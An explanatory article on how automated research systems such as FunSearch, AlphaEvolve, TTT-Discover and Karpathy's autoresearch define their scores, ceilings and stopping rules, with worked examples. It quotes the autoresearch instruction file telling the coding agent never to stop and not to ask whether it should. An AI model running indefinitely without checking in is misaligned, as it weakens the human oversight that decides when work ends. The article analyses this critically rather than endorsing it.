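# How automated machine-learning research systems state their goals: scores with no ceiling, and what ends a run

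## How automated research systems work, and three places where a limit can be set

An automated research system uses a large language model to run a search. The model writes a change to some code, another program tests the changed code and returns a number, and the system keeps or discards the change according to a fixed rule, then repeats the cycle. People use such systems to find mathematical constructions, make software run faster and train other models more cheaply. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines one large family, evolutionary coding agents, by four parts: a task specification with a program that scores candidates, a store of candidate programs, one or more language models that write new candidates, and a search procedure that selects the candidates used in the next round. The list does not include a level at which the result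 is good enough.

The loop is older than language models. Engineers had long used search programs to tune hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, fixed before training starts) and to find neural network architectures. Language models were then used to propose what to try. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which GPT-4 guided a hyperparameter search about as well as Bayesian optimization, an established statistical method. In December 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which evolves a single function. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) credits earlier work led by Joel Lehman with first showing that a language model coupled to an automatic scorer can form a self-improvement loop. FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, edits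 whole files. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it on 14 May 2025, some Google Cloud customers got access that December (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), and it went on general sale on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch* (2026), a small code repository that lets a coding agent work overnight on the training of a small language model.

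### The loop, with five candidates

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces AlphaEvolve through a puzzle. The goal is to draw as many lines as possible between pairs of 50 points without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. The usual approach, hill climbing, starts from a random drawing and makes small changes, keeping those that increase the number of lines, until no small change helps. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also use hill climbing, but they change a program that builds the drawing instead of the drawing itself. Calling a language model takes far more computation than adding a line, so the search has fewer steps. The advantage is that many of the best drawings can be produced by short programs, while the many mediocre ones where a hill climber gets stuck often can't.

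*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the cycle in six lines of code. The controller draws a parent program and a few others for inspiration from the database, then builds a prompt from them. The language model generates a list of edits. The controller applies the edits, runs the evaluator (the program that executes a candidate and returns its score), and stores the new program with its results.

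In an invented run on the 50-point puzzle, the baseline, the program the run starts from, draws 120 lines. The score is the number of lines. A candidate's score counts only if it passes a gate, a pass-or-fail check that the drawing has no triangle and no four-line loop. The budget allows five candidates.

| Candidate | Proposed change | Gate | Score | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try the pairs in random order | pass | 131 | 131 |
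| 2 | Skip the check for triangles | fail | none | 131 |
| 3 | Start with the busiest points | pass | 127 | 131 |
| 4 | Build from a symmetric pattern | pass | 150 | 150 |
| 5 | Change one constant in that pattern | pass | 149 | 150 |

The selection rule keeps candidates 1 and 4. Candidate 2 may well have drawn hundreds of lines, which is why the gate comes first. (Georgiev and colleagues subtract a penalty for forbidden shapes instead, so that a nearly legal drawing still earns something.)

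Keeping only the single best program is the simplest selection rule, and close to what autoresearch does. Other systems keep a crowd. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computation on encrypted data, only correct programs near the top of the ranking go back into the database. FunSearch stores every correct program and lets chance decide which ones the model sees next. It groups programs with identical scores on all test inputs, and picks group *i*, with average score *sᵢ*, with probability

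P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. Add 1,000 to every score and the probabilities stay the same, because the extra factor cancels. Only the gaps between candidates matter. FunSearch also divides its programs into separate populations, called islands, and every four hours it wipes out the half of them whose best programs score lowest, however good those programs are.

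All these rules compare candidates with one another. In the invented run, candidate 4 survives because the other candidates drew fewer lines. The rule would keep it whether 150 was the best possible score or a poor one.

### Maximizing, satisficing and the budget

The best possible drawing for this puzzle has 175 lines. No line joins two neighbours of the same point *v*, since that would make a triangle, and two neighbours of *v* share no other neighbour, since that would make a four-line loop. The lines leaving the neighbours, apart from those back to *v*, therefore all end at different points. These endpoints and the neighbours themselves are all among the 49 points other than *v*, so the neighbours' line counts add up to at most 49. When these totals are summed over all 50 choices of *v*, a point with *d* lines is counted *d* times and contributes *d* each time. The squares of the 50 line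 counts therefore total at most 50 × 49, and their mean is at most 49. The square of the mean is never more than the mean of the squares, so the average point has at most 7 lines. Each line has two ends, so there are at most 50 × 7 / 2 = 175 lines. The Hoffman–Singleton graph has exactly 175.

So 175 is the ceiling, the highest score mathematically possible, and the invented run finishes with headroom of 25. Researchers rarely know the ceiling. For example, Novikov and colleagues note that nobody knows the smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices, despite decades of effort.

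A target is a score that someone fixes in advance as good enough. If the run had a rule to stop on reaching a target of 130, it would have ended after candidate 1. With a target of 145, it would have ended after candidate 4 and saved one evaluation.

The American social scientist Herbert Simon named this way of choosing "satisficing". His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* described the "economic man" of traditional theory, who maximizes by working out which option takes him to the highest attainable point on his scale of preferences. Simon doubted that real people and firms choose like this. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) summarizes his alternative as searching for an option that meets an aspiration level, without optimizing. The encyclopedia entry *Satisficing Behavior* gives the example of a shopper who sets a level, looks at products in turn and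 buys the first one that reaches it. Meeting the standard therefore ends a satisficer's search, but a maximizer prefers more, so something else has to end the search.

Neither satisficing nor optimizing is better in general. Artinger and colleagues find that satisficing typically does worse under risk, where the chooser can list the options and their probabilities, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where the chooser can't. Searching through programs that nobody has written yet looks more like uncertainty. But their survey draws on economics, psychology and management, so it is at most a reason to take targets seriously in program search.

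In practice, a run usually ends when it reaches a budget limit on time, candidates, tokens or money, whatever its score. The commercial version of AlphaEvolve keeps these limits separate from the goal. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* states that the system "strictly maximizes all numerical metrics". A run counts as completed when it has used its allotted number of programs (100 by default, 100,000 at most) or reached a limit on generations. A separate time limit stops the run after 24 hours by default and after seven days at most. The run settings have no field for a score at which to stop.

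By contrast, Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes a search that continues until it finds a solution meeting "the overall performance targets required for the use case". The two descriptions can both be true, because a customer can watch the scores and pause the run by hand, or write a script that does so. But then the customer sets the target outside the run's configuration, and an auditor who reads only the configuration will not find it.

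Academic runs also often last a fixed number of iterations. Pelleriti and colleagues allotted 100 iterations to each of their 121 runs across four frameworks. The median run reached its best program about three quarters of the way through on mathematical tasks and about halfway through on competitive programming tasks, then continued to the hundredth iteration without improving on it.

Some limits apply to each experiment but do not end the run. Fortune (2026) relays an analyst's description of autoresearch as having three components: one file the agent may edit, one metric, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. That limit, five minutes of training, makes candidates comparable and sets the pace of an overnight run at roughly twelve experiments an hour.

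### Three questions for an audit

An automated research system can have a limit on its goal, on a single run, or on the programme, which is the series of runs that people launch one after another towards the same end. Information about each comes from a different place, and a system may have a limit on one but not on the others.

If a system counts any score as enough, that number will have been fixed beforehand in the evaluator or the written instructions. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* explains that customers have to design the evaluator themselves, so on that service setting a target is up to them. Gates and ceilings are easy to mistake for targets. A gate is a minimum that every candidate must meet, and the search for higher scores begins only above it. A ceiling is the point where improvement becomes impossible, but that information isn't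 in the loop unless someone writes it in. Even if candidate 4 had drawn 175 lines, the model would still have written candidate 5.

A limit can also be set on the run, by deciding what ends the search. A search can end when it uses up a budget, reaches a target, or goes a long time without progress, or when a person stops it. FunSearch lets the user retrieve the best programs found so far at any time, so a person can stop the run when a result looks useful, without defining "useful" in advance. Fortune reports that the autoresearch instruction file has a stopping criterion, but the text of the file reproduced by Verdent, a seller of coding tools, contains instructions for the agent never to stop and not to ask whether it should.

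A limit can also be set at the level of the programme, on whether another run follows when one ends. Hard problems usually take more than one run. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran 140 separate experiments on one version of the cap set problem, which asks for the largest collection of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. Four of the 140 found the record set of 512 points in eight dimensions. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* reports that the payments company Klarna explored about 6,000 candidates over three weeks. Under the present seven-day cap, a search of that length would take at least three runs.

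The goal may also change from one run to the next. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer the system towards valid solutions. In autoresearch, the human rewrites the instruction file between runs, and Karpathy says the aim is to find the version that "achieves the fastest research progress". The rewriting therefore also has a maximizing goal, and Karpathy doesn't name a rate of progress that would be fast enough.

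A target inside each run therefore doesn't necessarily limit the programme as a whole. Suppose a team working on the 50-point puzzle tells each run to stop as soon as it beats the current record. The run that reaches 151 stops, the next must reach 152, and so on, so the programme maximizes even though every run satisfices. The opposite can also happen. A team could do a single run with no target and a budget of five candidates, then take its 150 lines and move on to other work.

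### Two senses of "open-ended"

People call systems like these open-ended, which can mean two things. It can mean that the system keeps trying to raise a score, as discussed so far, or that it keeps producing new kinds of things, a sense that comes from research on artificial life and evolution.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give this second meaning a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be programs, designs or strategies, and an observer tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if, for any fixed t and any later artifact T, there is a still later T′ with a larger expected error:

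E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always helps, so that for any t′ between t and T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

An open-ended system has to produce things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. A television showing random static doesn't qualify, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, nothing further surprises them. A television that jumps at random between unrelated channels keeps surprising the observer, but it doesn't qualify either, because earlier channels don't help them predict the next.

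The definition does not include a score, and Hughes and colleagues note that open-ended systems often lack well-defined objectives that anyone could modify. Some researchers see this as an advantage. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued in 2015 that the stepping stones to a remarkable result often look nothing like the result, so a search that rewards only resemblance to the goal discards them. Hughes and colleagues give the example of POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them. By moving agents from one course to another, POET solved courses that direct optimization could not.

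A system can maximize an objective and also be open-ended. The Go program AlphaGo trained towards the fixed objective of winning, and Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that those players could learn from. Hughes and colleagues also cite FunSearch as a promising use of evolution on code, though one confined to specific domains. A run can also maximize without producing anything novel. For example, a search on the 50-point puzzle might spend a week adjusting the constants of one symmetric pattern.

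Novelty can also run out. Hughes and colleagues allow for this by including a time horizon in the definition. AdA, an agent trained on billions of variants of simulated tasks, stops looking novel after about a month of training because its task space and network are limited. That limit is a measurable property of the system and its surroundings, rather than a target someone chose. A search for novelty without a fixed objective has no score on which to set a target, so a person who wants it to end must limit its time or resources, or decide when to stop watching.

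## Writing the goal as a number: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both require the user to write an evaluator before starting a run. The prompt can describe the goal in words, but the system selects candidates only by the evaluator's score. Google now publishes rules for writing evaluators.

### FunSearch, the forerunner

A FunSearch user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, which can be trivial. Romera-Paredes and colleagues got better results when they also wrote a skeleton, fixed code around the one function that the language model can change. For the cap set problem, the skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line of three. The model rewrites only the function that assigns the priorities, and the score is the size of the finished set.

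Each prompt contains two earlier programs from the same island, sorted by score, followed by the header of a third function, whose body the model writes. When FunSearch discards the programs in the weaker half of the islands, it restarts each of those islands from the best program of a surviving island.

Since 4 of 140 runs found the record cap set of 512 points, a single run succeeds about 3% of the time, and a user would need about 104 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Peran and colleagues treat this as a reproducibility problem and want open systems to report the whole distribution of results instead of the best case. That would help anyone deciding whether to pay for another run. The low success rate doesn't weaken the result itself, though, because anyone can check the 512 points.

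FunSearch also searched for admissible sets, which are collections of vectors that show how to combine small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. Each vector has *n* coordinates, of which *w* are not zero, and no two vectors may have their non-zero entries in exactly the same positions. The size of the set is therefore limited to the number of ways to choose *w* positions out of *n*. For *n* = 15 and *w* = 10 the limit is 3,003, and two of five runs found a set of that size. This took about two million programs, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the cost of such an experiment at $800 to $1,400. When they replaced the language model with random changes to the code, the search was still at least 240 vectors short of the limit after more than 50 million programs.

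### How AlphaEvolve works

In AlphaEvolve, the user marks each block of code that the system may rewrite with comment lines at its start and end. Everything outside the blocks stays fixed and connects them to the evaluator. One run can change several blocks together, such as the optimizer and the loss function of a training program. The evaluator returns one or more named numbers, and by convention higher is better for each.

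The prompt contains earlier programs and their scores, instructions, and any background the user adds, such as equations or papers. Each edit the model returns consists of a passage to find and its replacement. Novikov and colleagues combined Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast and supplied many candidates, with the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro, which supplied occasional better ones. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included cheaper ones, perhaps because the weaker models add variety.

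The program database combines FunSearch's islands with an idea from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds, so that one successful design doesn't crowd out the rest. New candidates go through a cascade of tests, starting with small, easy ones. Each stage has a pass mark, which only determines whether a candidate moves on to a harder test.

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model samples, while FunSearch used millions, so AlphaEvolve can use much slower evaluations. FunSearch needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. For AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues consider around 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible.

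For most of the mathematical problems, the candidates were search programs. The evaluator gave each program the best construction found so far and a fixed time limit, for example 1,000 seconds, then scored it on the best construction it reached. This starting point improved during the run, so programs that made large gains from a random start did well early on, and programs that made fine adjustments replaced them later.

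### What it achieved

| Task | What the score measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices | Multiplications needed | 48, down from 49 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Spheres touching a central sphere | 593, up from 592 |
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers | Performance in a simulator | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | Running time | 23% faster on average |
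| FlashAttention, a widely used component of language models | Running time | 32% faster |

The matrix result was the first improvement in this setting on an algorithm from 1969. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes in all, but for 3 × 3 matrices it only matched the best known count of 23. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

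In the data centers, a machine can run out of memory while its processors sit idle, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for choosing a machine for each job, and the evaluator tested it on past workloads in a simulator. Novikov and colleagues then checked the formula on recent workloads the search had not seen, and measurements after deployment matched the simulator's results. They also kept half of the input sizes out of the search for the Gemini code. The 23% speedup cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

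The AlphaEvolve paper justifies the engineering projects on the grounds that these components run repeatedly for a long time, so "any improvements are highly valuable". This is a reason to maximize the score, but it doesn't set a target, since a further 0.1% improvement would also be worth having as long as it saved more resources than were used to find it.

### Google's rules for a score

AlphaEvolve customers get two guides to scoring. In Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, "target" means the number to be maximized, not a level that would be good enough. The customer's evaluator has to compute that number without human help. It can use a formula, a speed test, a simulation or a check on held-out data. If only an expert can judge the result, Google Cloud suggests asking the expert to compare pairs of outputs, fitting a statistical model to the choices, and using that model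 as the evaluator. It advises against letting a language model grade candidates directly, because that is slow, noisy and easy to exploit.

The system only maximizes, so the second guide, Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches*, says to negate any number that should be minimized. A program that takes 120 milliseconds scores −120, and one that takes 90 milliseconds scores −90, which is higher. This score has an upper limit of zero, but no program can run in zero time, so the limit is of little use for deciding when to stop.

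Scores must also be monotonic, rising whenever the solution gets better. Taken literally, this requirement excludes a score that levels off once a program is fast enough. But correctness should be a pass/fail check, so that a wrong program gets a failure score however fast it is.

Many users care about several things at once, and the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. The ranking can then depend on the units. Suppose the baseline runs in 120 milliseconds and uses 400 megabytes of memory, and a candidate runs in 90 milliseconds and uses 440 megabytes. If the user adds the raw numbers and negates the sum, the baseline scores −520 and the candidate −530, so the baseline ranks higher. If the user first divides each number by its baseline value, as Google Cloud recommends, the baseline scores −2.00 and the candidate −1.85, so the candidate ranks higher.

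The evaluator can instead return the numbers separately. AlphaEvolve then keeps the best program on each number, along with any program that no other program beats on every number. Google Cloud recommends using at most five numbers, because with too many, almost no program is beaten on every number and the search loses direction.

Within these rules, the user can also set a level that counts as enough for one goal by turning it into a constraint. For instance, the user can maximize speed while requiring memory use below 500 megabytes, with a penalty for breaking that limit. Saving more memory below the limit then earns nothing, so the system satisfices on memory.

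### Partial success and tied candidates

Google Cloud also tells users to reward partial success, and gives the example of a program that plays matches in a tournament. Many candidates will win the same number of matches, so the guide adds a smaller term for points:

score = matches won + *w* × (points scored / points possible), with *w* < 1

Suppose there are ten matches and 200 possible points, and *w* is 0.5.

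| Candidate | Matches won | Points | Share of points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 40 | 0.20 | 3.10 |
| B | 3 | 120 | 0.60 | 3.30 |
| C | 4 | 60 | 0.30 | 4.15 |

A and B have the same number of wins, but B ranks higher because it has more points. C has half of B's points but ranks first because it won one more match. The share of points is never more than 1, so points can add at most *w*, which is less than the value of a win. If *w* were 5, B would score 6.0 and C 5.5, and the search would favour programs that score many points in matches they lose.

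Now suppose the user needs a program that wins at least six matches, and writes an evaluator that returns 1 for programs that do and 0 for the rest. A, B and C all score 0. FunSearch would put them in one group and favour the shorter programs, although length doesn't measure how well they play. With the graded scores they would form three groups, and FunSearch's selection formula, at a temperature of 0.5, would choose C as the parent of the next candidate 77% of the time, B 14% and A 9%.

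A search can need far more candidates with an all-or-nothing score than with graded scores. Suppose the starting program wins three matches, each change has a 1 in 20 chance of adding one win and otherwise has no effect, and the selection rule keeps a candidate only if its score is higher. With graded scores, each extra win takes 20 candidates on average, so the search gets from three wins to six after about 60. With the all-or-nothing score, a program with four wins scores 0 just like its parent, so the search discards it and starts again from three. To reach six wins, a single candidate must combine three successful changes. If every candidate tries three independent changes, the chance of this is 1 in 8,000.

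The same problem limits what these systems can be used for. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote in 2023 that FunSearch works best with a "rich" score, and that theorem proving was outside its scope because they saw no clear way to grade an unfinished proof. FunSearch suits a puzzle whose goal is to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible, because the evaluator can count the ones satisfied. Novikov and colleagues had a similar difficulty with matrix multiplication, where the count of multiplications is a whole number and seldom changes. They also scored each program on the fraction of random starts from which it reached its lowest count, to distinguish programs that reached it often from those that reached it only once.

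All this is an engineering reason to grade candidates below the bar, but a run can still have a bar. An all-or-nothing score harms the search because it records only whether a candidate reached the bar, so it can't rank those that fell short. The user who needs six wins can keep the graded score and add a separate rule that ends the run when a candidate wins six matches. The search still takes about 60 candidates on average. FunSearch's search for admissible sets had both a graded score and a point of completion, since the score counted vectors one by one and a set of 3,003 was complete.

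### Selecting for the best result instead of the average

A FunSearch or AlphaEvolve run is judged by its best program, and the thousands of worse ones don't count against it. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to training the language model itself. Its system, TTT-Discover, keeps updating the model's weights using the model's own attempts at a single problem.

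TTT-Discover uses a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good attempts. Reinforcement learning usually aims to raise the average reward, because people will keep using the trained model. TTT-Discover uses the model only to find one excellent solution, so the average doesn't matter, and training to raise it can even hinder the search. Suppose the fastest known version of some GPU code takes 2,000 microseconds. Getting to 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but a reward based on the inverse of the running time rises by only about 5%, so training on the average gives that breakthrough little extra weight.

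TTT-Discover therefore maximizes

J(θ) = E_s [ log E_a [ exp(β(s) · R(s, a)) ] ]

Here θ is the model's weights, *s* is an earlier solution used as a starting point, *a* is the model's attempt to improve it, and *R* is the reward. E is an average, taken first over attempts and then over starting points. The number β sets how strongly the highest rewards dominate.

For example, two models might work from the same starting point, one earning a reward of 5 every time and the other earning 10 once in ten attempts and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. With β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.50 for the steady model and 0.16 for the erratic one. With β = 1, it gives 5.0 and 7.7, so the erratic model scores higher. Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust β during training because a large value early on makes training unstable, and a small value later gives almost no signal when the remaining improvements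 are tiny.

A run has 50 training steps with 512 attempts each, costs about $500, and returns the highest-scoring of its 25,600 attempts. In one GPU programming contest, it produced code that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an Nvidia H100, against 1,371 for the best human entry. It also set a record on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which concerns how evenly the differences between two sets of numbers can be spread. Lower values are better, and it reached 0.380876, against AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. It did worse than AlphaEvolve on another problem, an inequality from analysis.

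Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a "discovery" as any solution that scores above the best known one, and add that a larger margin makes it more significant. A run that beats the best known score still completes its 50 steps. Each new record also raises the score needed for the next discovery, as in the 50-point example.

It is less clear how much the training adds. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also took 25,600 independent attempts from the untrained model and kept the best. This gave 0.380906 on the overlap problem, which also beat AlphaEvolve, but 5,390 microseconds on the H100 contest, much slower than the human entries. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that on a different set of GPU programming tasks, results were best after one or two training steps and got worse with more. It attributes the difference to how often attempts receive a useful reward, and suggests that longer exploration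 may help where rewards are rare. It also criticizes TTT-Discover for not including a comparison with plain sampling at equal compute. The comparison above matches the number of attempts but not the extra compute used for training.

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) raises a similar doubt about loops that don't train the model. Smith built an agent that forms, tests and revises hypotheses, and had it design an algorithm for finding patterns in DNA. Seven of ten versions of the loop did no better than repeated independent draws from the same model and prompt. By contrast, Novikov and colleagues had found that AlphaEvolve did worse on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers when every candidate started from the original program. Building on earlier candidates probably helps on some problems and not on others, but both studies still needed a score to choose the best candidate.

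*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) still aims to find the single highest-reward solution by the end of the run. It trains only a small model that suggests strategies, and leaves the larger model that writes the solutions unchanged.

Selecting for the best also affects when a run might end. The average score settles down as attempts accumulate, and a user can see that it has. But another attempt can only raise the best score so far or leave it the same, so the objective itself gives no reason to stop.

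### Whether the scores have ceilings

If the ceiling on a score were known, a run could stop on reaching it. For most of these mathematical scores, proofs only narrow the ceiling to a range.

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, beating a record of 592. The encyclopedia entry *Kissing number problem* lists a proven upper bound of 868, so the true maximum could be anywhere from 593 to 868. Searching for arrangements can only raise the lower end of this range, because lowering the upper end requires a proof that larger arrangements are impossible.

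AI agents have since raised the record from 593 to 604 on EinsteinArena, a platform run by the cloud computing company Together AI, where agents publish partial results and build on one another's work. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* that another system, the Station, later produced exact arrangements of 604 spheres. Their paper, from late September 2026, sets records in nineteen other dimensions but not in 11. The record in 11 dimensions can therefore rise by at most 264.

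AlphaEvolve gained only one sphere, but the next improvement gained 11, so a small gain doesn't show that the ceiling is close. Gains in other dimensions are just as uneven. Cohn and Li (2024) raised the lower bounds in dimensions 17 to 21 by between 256 and 2,048 spheres. Yang and colleagues gained one sphere in dimension 25 and 7,552 in dimension 39. They explain that an arrangement that looks full when described in one mathematical form can have room left in another. A score may therefore stop rising only because the search is using the wrong description.

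The same ambiguity affects the 75% of problems on which AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction. Novikov and colleagues think many of those constructions are already optimal, but the scores stop improving whether a run has reached the optimum or is stuck below it.

Mathematicians know the exact kissing number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In dimension 8 it is 240, so a run that reached 240 could stop, because no higher score is possible. For the other problems in this section, the gap between the best known result and the proven limit varies widely.

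| Problem | Result | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible set, *n* = 15, *w* = 10 | 3,003 (FunSearch) | 3,003 |
| Packing 100,000 items into bins | 0.03% more bins than the limit (FunSearch) | 0% |
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380876 (TTT-Discover) | 0.379005 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 604 (EinsteinArena) | 868 |
| Growth rate of cap sets | 2.2202 (FunSearch) | 2.756 |

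In the bin-packing problem, items arrive one at a time and a program must pack them into as few bins as possible. The usual rule, which puts each item where it leaves the least space, used 3.79% more bins than the proven lower bound. FunSearch's program used 0.03% more. A later program could save at most that 0.03% on the same data, so a user could reasonably stop there without knowing the exact optimum. On the overlap problem, TTT-Discover's improvement on AlphaEvolve closed only about 2.5% of the gap to the proven limit.

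Reaching the maximum score doesn't always solve the underlying problem. Mathematicians want admissible sets because they put a lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets, shown in the last row of the table. The complete set of 3,003 vectors, which reached the maximum score, gave a bound of 2.2195. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then searched for a much larger kind of admissible set and found 237,984 vectors out of a possible 346,104. Although incomplete, this set gave a better bound of 2.2202.

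## Instructing an agent to keep improving one number: the autoresearch loop

In Karpathy's autoresearch, a general-purpose coding agent such as Claude Code reads a short plain-English file and carries out the search itself. AlphaEvolve uses a controller program to keep a run going by repeatedly prompting the language model for more candidates. Autoresearch has no such program, so its instructions have to cover how long to continue as well as which number to improve.

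### The three files

Nobody edits `prepare.py` during a run. It downloads the training text, builds the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens a few characters long) and contains the evaluator. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* lists its constants: 300 seconds of training per experiment, passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and about 21 million tokens of validation text, which the model doesn't see in training.

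The agent edits `train.py`, roughly 630 lines of code that define and train a small language model. It may change anything in the file, including the model's size, the optimizer and the learning rate. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which reuses the task to test another system, lists what the agent may not change: the time limit, the scoring function, the amount of validation text, the data and the tokenizer. The agent also may not install new software packages.

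The human writes `program.md`, the instruction file. It describes the experiment loop, the rule for keeping a change and what to do after a crash.

### Bits per byte

The number to improve is val_bpb, short for validation bits per byte, which measures how well the trained model predicts the validation text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the model pays a cost of −ln *p*, in units called nats. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. *AutoScientists* (2026), which describes a team of agents working on the same task, gives the formula as the total cost divided by the length of the text. Written out for tokens with probabilities *pᵢ* and a text of *B* bytes, it is

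val_bpb = −Σᵢ ln pᵢ / (B × ln 2)

The factor ln 2 converts nats to bits. Lower is better, so the score to maximize is −val_bpb.

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens matters when two models split the text differently. Suppose the next word is "research", which is eight bytes long. One tokenizer treats it as a single token, to which the model assigns a probability of 1/256. The loss is 8 bits, or 1 bit per byte. Another tokenizer splits the word into "re" and "search", with probabilities of 1/4 and 1/64. The losses are 2 and 6 bits, which again add up to 8 bits, or 1 bit per byte. The average loss per token would be 8 bits for the first model and 4 for the second, although both predict the word equally well. *JANUS* (2026), another paper that uses the task, gives this as the advantage of the measure. The agent can't change the tokenizer in the default setup, so this mainly helps people who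 change the vocabulary between runs.

### One cycle

The agent first runs the unmodified script to get a baseline. It then thinks of a change, edits `train.py`, trains for five minutes and reads val_bpb from the output. If the number has fallen, the agent keeps the change and starts the next experiment from there. If not, it restores the previous code with git, a program that stores earlier versions of files. After a crash it may fix a simple bug and try again, but otherwise it counts the experiment as a failure and moves on.

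Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* reproduces the record of a run in which the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments. One of the changes it kept halved the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each update of its weights, from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. Smaller batches let the model make more updates in five minutes. A larger model learns more from each update but makes fewer of them in that time. The agent is therefore looking for the best model it can train in five minutes on its machine.

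As Karpathy points out, this makes results from different machines impossible to compare. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) moved the task from Karpathy's H100 to a much weaker RTX 3090, so it reports how far each system lowered val_bpb instead of the level it reached. Anyone adding a target would have the same difficulty, since a level that is easy to reach on one graphics card may be out of reach on another.

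### The instruction never to stop

In the text of `program.md` quoted by Verdent, Karpathy says the agent must not stop because the human might be asleep and expects it to continue "working indefinitely until you are manually stopped". Verdent adds that the words NEVER STOP are in capitals.

Fortune's report of a stopping criterion only partly fits this text. In *'The Karpathy Loop'*, Kahn (2026) relays the analyst Janakiram MSV's description of a criterion that sets how long a loop lasts and when the agent stops looping and reports back. The first part is right if a "loop" means one experiment, because training ends after five minutes, but the second doesn't fit the quoted text. Two other summaries agree with Verdent. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes the agent as looping forever, and a programmer's notes titled *karpathy/autoresearch* list "never stop" among the final instructions.

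Karpathy limits each experiment to five minutes of training but sets no limit on the run, in keeping with his stated aim of indefinite progress. Without the five-minute limit, the agent could lower val_bpb by training for longer, and a single experiment could take all night. Later loops often limit the run too. For example, the loop in *AgentDisCo* (2026), a web research system, stops when it reaches a target, after five rounds without a gain, or after twenty rounds in total.

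The instructions also tell the agent to weigh improvements in the score against the simplicity of the code. Karpathy tells the agent that a tiny improvement isn't worth keeping if it adds ugly complexity, and that deleting code without losing performance is always a win. He doesn't specify how large an improvement in bits per byte justifies each added line of code, so the agent has to judge each case. The simplicity rule can also conflict with the rule for reverting changes. If the agent deletes forty lines and val_bpb stays exactly the same, the simplicity rule says to keep the change, but Verdent describes the loop as undoing any change that leaves the number equal or worse.

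This preference makes some gains too small to bother with, but it doesn't set a level of val_bpb that counts as good enough. An agent that rejects an ugly improvement goes on to look for a cleaner one.

### Results

One of Karpathy's early runs lowered val_bpb from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in 126 experiments, a reduction of 2.8%. A model that gave each correct next byte the same probability would make the same gain by raising that probability from 50.1% to 51.1%.

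In a longer run, the agent did about 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. (At five minutes each, 700 experiments take 58 hours, so the run lasted more than two days or some experiments crashed early.) Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model. The time needed to train it to the quality of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. By contrast, val_bpb measures the quality reached in a fixed training time.

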